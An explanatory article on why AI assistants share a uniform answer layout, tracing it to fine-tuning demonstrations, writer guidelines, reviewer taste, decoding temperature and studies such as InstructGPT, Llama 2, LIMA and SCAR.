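# Demonstration Templates and Uniform Style in AI Assistants

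## How written examples teach a model its way of answering

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, which are programs that write text one piece at a time. At each step, the model computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and chooses one. Many assistants' answers follow the same pattern: they restate the question, give a list or numbered steps under headings, and close with a summary. Developers train assistants partly on example answers, and many of those examples have the same structure, which may explain the pattern.

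Take an ordinary question: why are the leaves on my basil plant turning yellow? One answer might run like this.

> You're most likely watering it too much. Basil roots rot in soggy soil, and yellow lower leaves are often the first sign. It should help to let the top of the soil dry out before you water again and to make sure the pot drains. If the soil is already dry, the problem may be too little light, because basil needs about six hours of sun a day.

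Here is the same advice in the familiar pattern.

> Yellow leaves on a basil plant can have several causes. Here are the most common ones:
>
> - **Overwatering:** Soggy soil makes the roots rot. Let the top of the soil dry out between waterings, and check that the pot drains.
> - **Too little light:** Basil needs about six hours of sun a day.
>
> In summary, yellow leaves usually come from too much water or too little light.

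The answers give nearly the same facts but differ in layout, which is the visible organisation of an answer, including its headings, lists, bold text and paragraphing, and the way it opens and closes. Layout and facts can't be fully separated, though, because the first answer commits to a likeliest cause, while the list presents both causes and leaves the reader to choose.

### From base model to assistant

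Training begins with a huge body of text, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can only continue text. It processes text as tokens, and *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a token may be a word, part of a word, punctuation or whitespace. Line breaks and the asterisks that make a word bold are therefore tokens or parts of tokens too. A base model given the basil question might answer it, but it might also add four more gardening questions, because a web page that contains one such question often contains others.

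*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings, for 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Last, they adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers to another 31,000 prompts scored higher with the reward model. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

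The ranking and adjustment steps together are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of preference optimization. Another form, direct preference optimization (DPO), doesn't use a reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. SFT still comes before preference optimization. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes as SFT, then typically DPO, with reinforcement learning as a third component, and explains that SFT is meant to teach a model to follow instructions with "the desired format and style". According to *Value Drifts* (2025), developers put preference optimization after SFT because this makes training more stable and improves the model's performance.

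Because SFT comes before preference optimization, its written examples influence which layouts contractors see when they compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that most of the answers InstructGPT's contractors compared came from models that had already been through SFT. The contractors could not choose a layout that never appeared in the answers they were given. Preference optimization can still make a layout much more or less common, but it starts from the layouts the model produces after SFT.

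### What the loss rewards

During SFT the model sees a prompt and an example answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make that answer more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the summed negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes it in this form, here for a single example:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

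Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of an n-token answer, y_{<t} is the part of the answer before that position, and θ is the model's parameters. The prompt is context and usually adds nothing to the loss. The loss over a dataset is the sum of the losses on its examples.

The loss formula treats a bullet point the same way as a fact. Suppose that at some stage of training the model gives a probability of 20% to the list marker that opens the first item in the second basil answer, and also 20% to the word "roots" a little later. Each adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. If training raises either probability to 90%, its contribution drops to about 0.11. The initial push on each token's raw score is also the same size, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is that token's probability minus one, or −0.8 in both cases.

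Layout patterns also recur far more often than particular facts. A fact about basil may occur in one example out of ten thousand, while a line break followed by a list marker may occur in thousands of them, on every subject. Each occurrence pushes the parameters in much the same direction.

Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured the imbalance in training answers to a set of housing law questions. They divided the answers into "payload", the tokens that state the answer, and "scaffold", the citations and stock prose around it. Citation strings took 81% of the weight in the loss, while the payload took 5%. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base under different weightings and tested how well it ranked the right legal answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and how often it picked the correct citation out of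 ten.

| Training | Ranking of legal answers | Correct citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 58% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.652 | 99% |
| Equal weight for each stretch of payload or scaffold | 0.769 | 97% |
| Largest scaffold groups left out of the loss | 0.768 | 38% |

What the model learned depended greatly on which parts of the text the loss covered and how heavily it weighted them. With ordinary SFT, the model learned the citations almost perfectly but the law rather poorly. Excluding the largest blocks of scaffold from the loss led it to learn the law, but it then did worse on citations than it had with no training.

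The figures apply to layout only by analogy, because legal text is an extreme case and a citation carries information that a bullet point doesn't. A share of the weight is also not the same as a share of the learning. Once a list has begun, the next list marker is easy to predict, so it adds almost nothing to the model's loss. The model probably learns most of what there is to learn about lists from a few tokens, especially the one at which a list either starts or doesn't.

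### Demonstrations, templates and chat markers

Ouyang and colleagues called the contractors' answers "demonstrations of the desired behavior", and the term is still used. A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer that the model learns to imitate. If a model wrote the answer, the demonstration is called synthetic.

A demonstration template is a fixed pattern that people follow when they write demonstrations. It may come from written guidelines, such as an instruction to contractors to restate the request and end with a summary, or it may be an unwritten habit. An exemplar is an answer that someone shows to a writer, or places in a prompt, as the pattern to copy. The second basil answer is part of a demonstration if a company trains a model on it, and an exemplar if the company pins it to the top of its guidelines for writers. The template is the answer's sequence of restatement,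 list and summary.

Engineers use the phrase "chat template" for the format that separates the messages in a conversation, not for a demonstration template. An assistant still only continues a sequence of tokens, so software adds special tokens and role labels, called chat markers here, to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, compares two assistants built on the base model Mistral-7B in its documentation page *Chat templates*. One uses markers at the start and end of each user message, and the other uses a label before each speaker's turn. Either model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers, and a model may continue writing the user's message if its prompt lacks the marker for the start of a reply.

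Chat markers show whose turn it is, while a demonstration template is a pattern for what goes inside the assistant's turn. A developer can change either one without changing the other, although markers that appear in every demonstration could also become a cue for the demonstrations' style.

### How a majority becomes a rule

How uniform do the examples have to be before the answers are uniform? A deliberately simplified case gives a feel for it. Treat layout as a single yes-or-no choice, list or no list, and suppose that 60% of the demonstrations use a list. If the model gives a list the probability q, its average loss on that choice is

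$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 0.6. A model that became certain of lists would pay an unbounded penalty on the other 40% of examples. The perfect imitator therefore reproduces the mixture, minority included.

What users see also depends on how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. For a temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities as they are, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes, so the imitator uses a list 60% of the time. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the share of lists becomes

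$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 69\%$$

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option, produces a list every time. By the same arithmetic, the minority shrinks quickly as the majority grows.

| Setting | Lists in 60% of demonstrations | Lists in 80% of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 67% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
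| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

Hydari and Iqbal work through a case with four options instead of two, where the probability of the most likely option rises from 64% at temperature 1 to 87% at 0.5. In principle, a lower temperature can therefore turn a modest majority in the examples into a fixed habit in the answers, without any preference training. But at temperature 1, pure imitation adds no uniformity that the examples didn't already have, which counts against the examples as a full explanation.

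Real answers differ from the sketch in two ways. First, the choice to use a list depends on the question. If writers use lists for nearly every recipe and hardly ever for condolences, a good imitator will do the same, so an overall figure of 60% is a poor guide to any particular answer. Second, temperature acts on one token at a time, not on a whole layout. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which squaring the probabilities of complete answers leaves 21% of the total on answers that begin with a particular uncertain token, while temperature 0.5, which squares them token by token, leaves 31%. The 69% above is exact only if a single token determines whether the answer will contain a list.

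### What it means for answers to be alike

The two basil answers are similar in content but very different in form. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines content as what a response says and form as how it says it, and finds that both affect how similar two answers seem to human readers. Embedding similarity, the usual automatic measure, turns each text into a vector of numbers and measures how close the vectors are. It tracks topic and meaning much better than layout. For one pair of answers in the study, embedding similarity was 0.852, which is high, but human raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. A high embedding score is therefore weak evidence that two answers share a layout.

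Researchers also use language models to score answers. Like reward models and human voters, these models may respond to an answer's form when the task is to assess its content.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-model repetition, where one model keeps giving similar answers to the same prompt, from similarity between models, where different models give similar answers to it. Neither implies the other. If one assistant always answers the basil question with the same bulleted list and another always uses the same two paragraphs, each repeats itself completely, but a user who switches between them still gets two different layouts. If every assistant instead draws on the same wide range of layouts, none is monotonous, but no one could tell them apart by layout.

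The claim under test is that AI assistants have come to share one layout and manner, whatever the question, because they were trained on demonstrations that followed a common template, which synthetic demonstrations then spread from model to model. Other possible causes are preference optimization and pretraining text in which the pattern was already common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, arguing that much of the similarity measured so far is what answers to the same prompt share anyway.

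## The instructions given to human writers: InstructGPT, OpenAssistant and Llama 2

The instructions that developers gave to the writers of demonstrations are the natural place to look for a common template. Three projects published enough to make this possible. Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI's contractors worked on InstructGPT. OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort to build an open assistant, released its answers and its rules, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) explained how the volunteers used them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described a similar process for the chat models that Meta built on its Llama 2 base models, but summarised the instructions to writers instead of printing them.

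Answers can become uniform even without a written rule. Writers may copy the layout of an example answer, and reviewers may approve answers in a familiar layout and send back the rest.

| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | About 40 contractors | Over 13,500 volunteers, in all roles | Annotators from outside vendors |
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 69,614 assistant messages | 27,540 |
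| Length | Not overly long (advice to evaluators) | Concise | No published rule |
| Lists | No published rule | Use Markdown to format them | No published rule |
| Order of parts | No published rule | No published rule | Safety answers only |
| Tone | Clear, kind and respectful (advice to evaluators) | Polite, friendly, consistent | Clear |

### Few rules about layout

Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They published the instructions for judging answers in the final evaluations, but not those for writing demonstrations. The code repository that OpenAI released with the paper likewise links to instructions for the final evaluations and for labelling toxic text.

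The evaluation instructions discourage the familiar pattern. OpenAI told evaluators that a helpful answer uses clear language, isn't overly long or rambling, and doesn't repeat information from the question. The writers may have had different advice, since the instructions changed during the project, but most of their answers were too short for the pattern anyway. Contractors wrote about nine in ten of the prompts themselves, and half of the answers to those prompts had 18 tokens or fewer (roughly a dozen words). The median answer to customers' prompts was 39 tokens. At 65 words, the bulleted basil answer is longer than at least three quarters of the answers to contractors' prompts.

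These demonstrations can't often have taught the full sequence of restatement, list and summary, but they may have taught lists, because some users asked for them outright. About 11% of customers' prompts were for brainstorming, and one example Ouyang and colleagues give is a request to list five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

OpenAssistant had the most explicit rules about layout. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the project, told volunteers in its *Guidelines* to break up longer replies with paragraphs and line breaks, and to write lists, tables and code in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It did not tell them when to use a list. LAION also wanted a consistent style and tone, but did not prescribe an opening, order of parts or closing.

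Some of its rules about content come closer to a template. When a user wanted the assistant's opinion, the volunteer had to present at least two common viewpoints and attribute none of them to the assistant. Replies on medicine, law and other high-risk subjects had to warn of the dangers, admit that the assistant could be wrong, and tell the user to consult a professional before acting, though the writer could put these parts in any order.

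LAION asked volunteers in its guidelines to write concise replies, but the project's website had a progress bar, not mentioned in the guidelines, that encouraged longer messages. It appeared under the box where volunteers typed their replies.

### An order of parts for safety answers

Meta prescribed a template in the strict sense only for safety answers. Touvron and colleagues had annotators write prompts that might draw an unsafe answer, then write the answer the model should give. That answer should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks to the user, and finally offer additional information if possible.

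In one of the paper's sample demonstrations, an annotator responds to a request for a brutal roast that includes swearing. The annotator apologises and refuses, says that insulting language is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. The reply roughly follows the prescribed order but has no list, heading or summary.

The model learned the parts of the sequence after only a few thousand safety demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues found that it addressed safety concerns, explained why a topic might be sensitive and added helpful information, often in more detail than the average annotator. They then stopped collecting safety demonstrations and relied on RLHF. This match between the instructions and the model's behaviour is the clearest sign in the three projects that a written template influenced a model's answers. It isn't proof, because they report no comparison with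 a model trained on safe answers that followed a different order. An assistant that has to decline a request politely might arrive at a similar sequence anyway.

Meta also gave answer templates directly to the model. The researchers put an instruction in front of a risky prompt, had the model answer, then trained it to give that answer without the instruction. They called this context distillation, and it produces synthetic demonstrations. Some were general instructions to be responsible or respectful, while others contained a numbered template for the type of risk. For misinformation, the steps were to refute the false claim, add context and evidence, and encourage the user to look further.

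Meta's safety reward model gave higher scores to answers the model wrote from a template than to answers it wrote from a generic instruction, which gave Meta evidence for preferring templates. Part of the advantage may be circular, because the reward model was trained on the choices of annotators who picked the safer answer under Meta's guidelines, and those guidelines already favoured a sequence similar to the template's.

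The paper prints two answers to a request for a silly guide to convincing someone that the moon landing was a hoax, one produced with the template and one with the generic instruction. With the template, the model wrote three paragraphs: a refusal, some remarks on fact-checking, and an offer of further help. The template's numbers don't appear in the answer. With the generic instruction, the model also refused, gave reasons and then offered help, but in one paragraph. In this example, at least, the template seems to have split a familiar sequence into paragraphs rather than created it.

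### Examples and reviewers

The influence of examples is harder to trace. LAION linked its guidelines to a separate document of examples, and Meta showed its annotators examples of answers to avoid. OpenAssistant's volunteers also saw one another's replies when they rated or ranked them, and could have picked up habits that were in no guideline. Kilcher and colleagues report that a few very active users contributed a significant share of the dataset, and warn that it probably over-represents those users' values and interests. It would also over-represent their formatting habits.

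At Meta, content managers reviewed the demonstrations and approved only those that met the guidelines. They could edit an answer to improve its "structure, cohesiveness and style", and they rejected any that needed major changes and gave written feedback. Meta had also used four tests to select its annotators. One covered writing style, and another required candidates to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions about grading and ranking answers. A shared taste in layout could have influenced each of these steps without appearing in any rule.

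OpenAssistant relied on volunteers to rank replies, and LAION told them to penalise replies that were hard to read because they lacked formatting. LAION set no penalty for too much formatting, although it told rankers to penalise padding and to ignore length itself. Writers earned extra points when others ranked their replies highly. Kilcher and colleagues then trained one version of the open model Falcon on only the top-ranked conversations. The rankers' taste therefore affected both what volunteers had reason to write and what the model learned from.

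Even a mild preference among reviewers can change the mix of formats in the training data. Suppose half of all submitted answers use a list, and reviewers approve 90% of those but only 60% of the others. Of every 100 submissions, they approve 45 with lists and 30 without, so answers with lists make up 60% of the training data. Writers who notice which answers are sent back will use more lists in the next batch.

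Meta's experience suggests that this kind of filtering has limits. Touvron and colleagues write that even proficient annotators differ significantly in how they write, and that a model trained on their answers learns this diversity, including the poor answers. They credit RLHF with removing the worst answers. They were concerned more with quality than layout, but this is still evidence against the idea that rules and reviewers had already made the demonstrations uniform.

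Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons between answers, or roughly 50 for every demonstration. Instructions for judges may therefore matter more than instructions for writers, and projects borrow them from one another. Lambert (2023) based *Comparison Labeling Instructions* partly on OpenAI's public evaluation guidance. He asked raters to choose the answer they personally found more useful, and left out OpenAI's advice against long answers and against repeating the question.

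### Drafts from chatbots

If a writer drafts with a chatbot, a demonstration presented as human is actually synthetic, possibly without the developer's knowledge. OpenAI's contractors wrote the InstructGPT demonstrations before ChatGPT was available, but OpenAssistant's volunteers could easily use it. LAION forbade them to paste in ChatGPT's text. The organisers banned people they caught doing so, deleted their contributions, and searched the dataset for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues accept that some users may still have entered text automatically, and don't estimate how much remained. Separately, about 5% of the messages in the full dataset are labelled as synthetic.

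A search for stock phrases can't detect a borrowed layout, so it is most likely to miss drafts that resemble a chatbot's only in their layout. The bulleted basil answer, for example, contains no stock phrases, and a volunteer who pasted it in would have looked like a careful writer who followed the Markdown rule.

Some users told the OpenAssistant team that its models sounded less robotic than commercial ones. That would make sense if humans really wrote most of the demonstrations, but these reports are anecdotal, and the models differed from commercial assistants in many other ways.

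Paid annotators could also submit chatbot text as their own once ChatGPT was public. Touvron and colleagues say Meta's reviewers checked whether an answer fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, was free of errors and avoided harmful content. They do not mention a check for chatbot text.

### Commercial guides

Companies don't publish most of the guides they give to contractors, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies contractors to AI developers, left confidential training materials for three of those developers in unsecured Google Docs. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that lists websites gig workers on Claude should use or avoid. Futurism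 describes Surge safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, on subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Surge told *Inc.*, the magazine that found the guidelines, that they were several years old and purely for internal research.

The two Surge documents concern sources and safety, but commercial guides may still have rules about layout. Reporters look for security lapses and disturbing content, and have little reason to print a rule about bullet points. Uniform answers don't prove that writers were given a template, because reviewers' taste, chatbot drafts or preference optimization could each produce the same result. Developers now publish some formatting rules for the models themselves, but those don't show what instructions human writers received.

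The staffing firms could also make different companies' models more alike, even without synthetic data, because writers who move between clients could take their habits with them. Ouyang and colleagues recruited some of InstructGPT's contractors through Scale AI, and the leaked files show the same firm working for Meta, Google and xAI. Touvron and colleagues found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model's performance, but they don't report whether vendors' work differed in layout. To test whether writers carry habits between clients, researchers would need the demonstrations that one firm produced for several clients, which developers rarely release.

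## A thousand examples in one style: LIMA

Researchers at Meta and three universities deliberately chose a common style and published their reasons. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations and named the result LIMA. They wanted varied prompts but answers in one style, that of a helpful AI assistant. LIMA went through no preference optimization, so its layouts can only come from the demonstrations or from pretraining. Their source is therefore easier to trace than in InstructGPT or Llama 2, where RLHF followed SFT.

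### Where the thousand answers came from

| Source | Demonstrations | Average answer, in tokens | Share of all answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |
| Reddit stories and poems | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions (set tasks such as summarising) | 50 | 92 | 1% |

Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, whose top answer scored at least 10, then filtered the answers for style. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. They also removed links, images and other markup, but kept code blocks and lists. Both basil answers would have been too short, at under 400 characters each. The filters favoured answers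 long enough to need some structure, and lists were the only structure left in ordinary prose apart from paragraphs.

The team used article titles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, as prompts and the whole articles as answers. They replaced the usual opening, "This article...", with "The following answer...". The sample they print has an introductory paragraph, a heading ("Part 1 of 3") and a bulleted list in which each item starts with a short instruction. The wikiHow articles made up a fifth of the demonstrations but about half of the answer tokens. Because the loss is computed over tokens, they also had about half the weight in training, or probably a little less, since training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens.

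The researchers wrote 200 answers themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone. In many of them, they acknowledged the question before answering it. They report that this consistent format generally improved the model's performance in preliminary experiments, and guess that it helps the model reason in steps, much as the prompt "let's think step-by-step" does. They give no figures for these experiments and don't explain how they measured performance.

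The rule covers only the opening, but some of the answers follow the rest of the familiar pattern too. One reply to a researcher nervous about attending a first conference agrees that the experience can be bewildering, gives "some tips" in a bulleted list, and closes with a reassurance that starts with "Ultimately". LIMA's answer to a parent whose daughter was bored with her classmates also moves from sympathy to "a few ideas" in five bullets, then to a closing paragraph on the most important thing to do. But when someone asked how to break up a colleague's relationship, LIMA replied in three plain paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues chose which answers to print, and they don't report how often LIMA used each layout.

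### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues built the dataset to test their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, their word for the later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Under this view, a base model can already write like a textbook, a forum or an advice column, and training on the demonstrations teaches it which style to use. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

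Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with other assistants' on 300 prompts, most written by the researchers. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on an AI forum, objects that these figures combine wins with ties, which makes LIMA look better than the separate figures do.

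| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |

The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative, because Zhou and colleagues trained Alpaca from the same base model as LIMA, on 52,000 model-written demonstrations. LIMA did better with a thousand chosen answers. But the two datasets differ in quality and source as well as in uniformity, so the result can't show how much the common style contributed.

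The post also complains that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. Without them, it is hard to tell whether people liked LIMA's answers for their content or their presentation. One reader replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, since test questions can leak into training data. Both points seem fair, and later researchers ran the missing tests.

### Six examples and thirty conversations

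Early versions of LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. Zhou and colleagues added six demonstrations with such requirements, including a product page with sections called Highlights, About the Product and How to Use. They then asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named parts, although none of the six demonstrations was a marketing plan. The model trained without the six wrote an executive summary and its own list of contents, while the model trained with them used the five requested headings and put bullet points under each.

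The evidence for this is limited. Zhou and colleagues tried a few prompts, judged that the answers had greatly improved, and printed two pairs of answers without scores. The test shows that six examples can have this effect, but not how reliably.

A model that imitates its demonstrations would normally use a structure found in a minority of them in only a minority of its answers. This result is different because the prompts specify the structure. The model only has to learn to follow such a request, and it had probably learned from pretraining what a marketing plan looks like. It also trained on each example several times, because the team chose versions of LIMA that had gone through the data between five and ten times.

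The paper has better measurements for conversation. The original 1,000 demonstrations contain only single questions and answers, and in test conversations LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 example conversations to the training data, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The test covered only ten conversations, but the result supports the idea that a few examples can bring out a way of answering that the base model could already produce.

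### A top mark for headings and lists

Zhou and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to find out which properties of the data mattered. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. A 5 is for an answer that is clear, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organised. A 6 is for an answer with the same strengths that is also easy to follow "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". Read literally, the scale has no mark for an excellent, well-organised answer in plain paragraphs.

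This wording may have affected several results. Models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than models trained on unfiltered ones. The filters removed short answers, and longer answers have more room for lists, so part of that difference may be due to layout. Scores also levelled off as the training set grew up to sixteenfold. If a model learns from the first couple of thousand examples when to use lists, its scores on a scale that rewards lists will stop rising early, even if it is still learning other things.

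ChatGPT's grades for LIMA's answers also rose during training, while LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen. Zhou and colleagues conclude that how well a model predicts such answers is a poor guide to the quality of its own. A stronger habit of using lists could produce part of this pattern.

However, the scale can't explain why models trained on wikiHow articles, which are full of headings and steps, scored lower than models trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to wikiHow's prompts, which are all "how to" questions.

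In the main human comparison, people instead chose the better of two answers or said that neither was significantly better. Their instructions did not mention layout, and GPT-4 received the same instructions when the team repeated the comparison with a model judge. People and model judges may still favour lists without being told to, but the wording of the 1-to-6 scale did not produce LIMA's main results.

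### Style comes quickly, reasoning slowly

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, separated style from skill by sorting models' mistakes. They trained Llama 3 base models on increasing numbers of maths problems and of questions that require two facts in sequence. Every training answer broke the problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn, and marked off the final answer. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for formatting errors and reasoning errors. Formatting errors fell after 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

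This format is stricter than a preference for bullet points, but the result fits what one would expect from the loss. The examples all use the same format, but each poses a new problem. The researchers did the work at Scale AI, so the finding that more data helps is also good for the company's business.

They then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's data and one on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths problems and the other solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the question from LIMA's human comparison, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths version's only 0.24%. A model can therefore get a high preference score even when most of its answers are wrong. On the two-fact questions, though, GPT-4o preferred the version with task-specific training, by 57% to 20%.

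In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of an assistant's training is style. They trained a Llama 2 base model to copy its chat version, but changed only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Changing this layer can make the model prefer different words, but it doesn't change how the model processes the question. The change recovered an average of 58% of the chat version's gains in maths, about four-fifths of its gains in truthfulness, and all of its gains on tests of toxicity and harmful requests.

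One of their examples is a maths problem about the cost of some pastries. The chat model restates the question ("To find the total cost..."), lists the costs in numbered steps and closes with a sentence that begins "Therefore". With only the new last layer, the base model has learned the format of a worked solution. It restates the question, goes through the costs item by item and ends with a "Therefore". But its arithmetic is still unreliable, and it adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

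LIMA's own data did less well in this test. Training the 7-billion-parameter base model on it raised maths accuracy from 3.7% to 5.8%, compared with 23% for the chat version, and made the model slightly worse on toxicity and harmful requests. The model was much smaller than LIMA, but the result casts doubt on the idea that 1,000 good examples are enough for every purpose. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* similarly argues that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat-style tests, but that the gains don't always extend to harder abilities.

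Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

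Here P is a program that can use the model, and P's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it needs. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the minimum length, so the researchers look for short programs that work. One such program, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on grade-school maths from below 30% to 72.2%.

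On this definition, Vergara-Browne and colleagues can accept the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues and still keep the hypothesis, because a small amount of information can be enough for a good score even though the best possible score takes far more. Neither team measured layout, such as headings and lists, but a preference for bullet points probably takes no more information than a large improvement in maths.

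### Why one style pays

Developers have a reason to want uniform answers, because models learn from them more quickly. Suppose that 60% of demonstrations use a list and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones. A model's average loss on that choice can't fall below about 0.67, however long it trains. If every demonstration uses a list, the loss on that choice can fall close to zero after relatively few examples. Needing fewer examples matters when experts have to write each one. Zhou and colleagues describe writing varied prompts and uniform answers as laborious.

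Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested whether consistent style helps. They divide style into linguistic form (sentence structure, connecting words, punctuation and layout) and "instructional surprisal" (how unexpected the answer's content is, given the question). They paired prompts from LIMA with the original human answers, with GPT-3.5 rewrites meant to keep the human content but change its form, or with answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each set, and a model judge compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's.

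| Training answers | Variation in layout | Variation in surprisal | Helpfulness (rated by GPT-4) | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.37 | 1.53 | 3.86 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites | 0.64 | 1.52 | 3.79 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 from scratch | 0.58 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 5.7% |

The variation columns give standard deviations, so a lower number means more consistent answers. LIMA's human answers were carefully selected but still less consistent than either set from GPT-3.5. The human answers also had more layout features per sentence on average, 0.43 against 0.26 for the answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch.

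The win rates are low throughout, and the judge may have liked text that sounded like a model's. Answers from the weaker Llama 2 13B had a helpfulness score of only 3.29, yet training on them produced a win rate of 6.2%, higher than training on the human answers or on GPT-3.5's. Li and colleagues' programming tests are better evidence because they run the code instead of relying on a judge's taste. Models trained on human answers solved 26.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 29.8% for models trained on rewrites and 31.0% for models trained on answers written from scratch. Training on Llama 2 13B's faulty code answers brought no such gain, so a consistent style couldn't make up for poor content.

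Li and colleagues then built SCAR, a program that ranks demonstrations so that developers can keep only the best. From a mixture of 320,000 demonstrations, it selected 5,000 that produced a win rate of 5.6%, compared with 3.9% for the full set. But SCAR's standard of consistency is based on a chatbot's writing. The researchers trained it to rank GPT-3.5's own answers above its rewrites, and the rewrites above human answers, provided that the answers were good enough. A developer who uses SCAR to filter human data will therefore tend to keep answers from the people who write most like GPT-3.5, which could spread a chatbot's style even if the developer adds no synthetic demonstrations.

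A consistent style can use a different layout for each kind of task. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes a method that rewrites training answers into hand-written formats for 46 kinds of task, including a separate one for emails. Each format is a demonstration template in the strict sense. The formats would make answers to the same kind of request more alike while keeping a recipe distinct from an email. The benefit of consistency depends on whether the model can predict the layout, and the kind of request can be enough for that.

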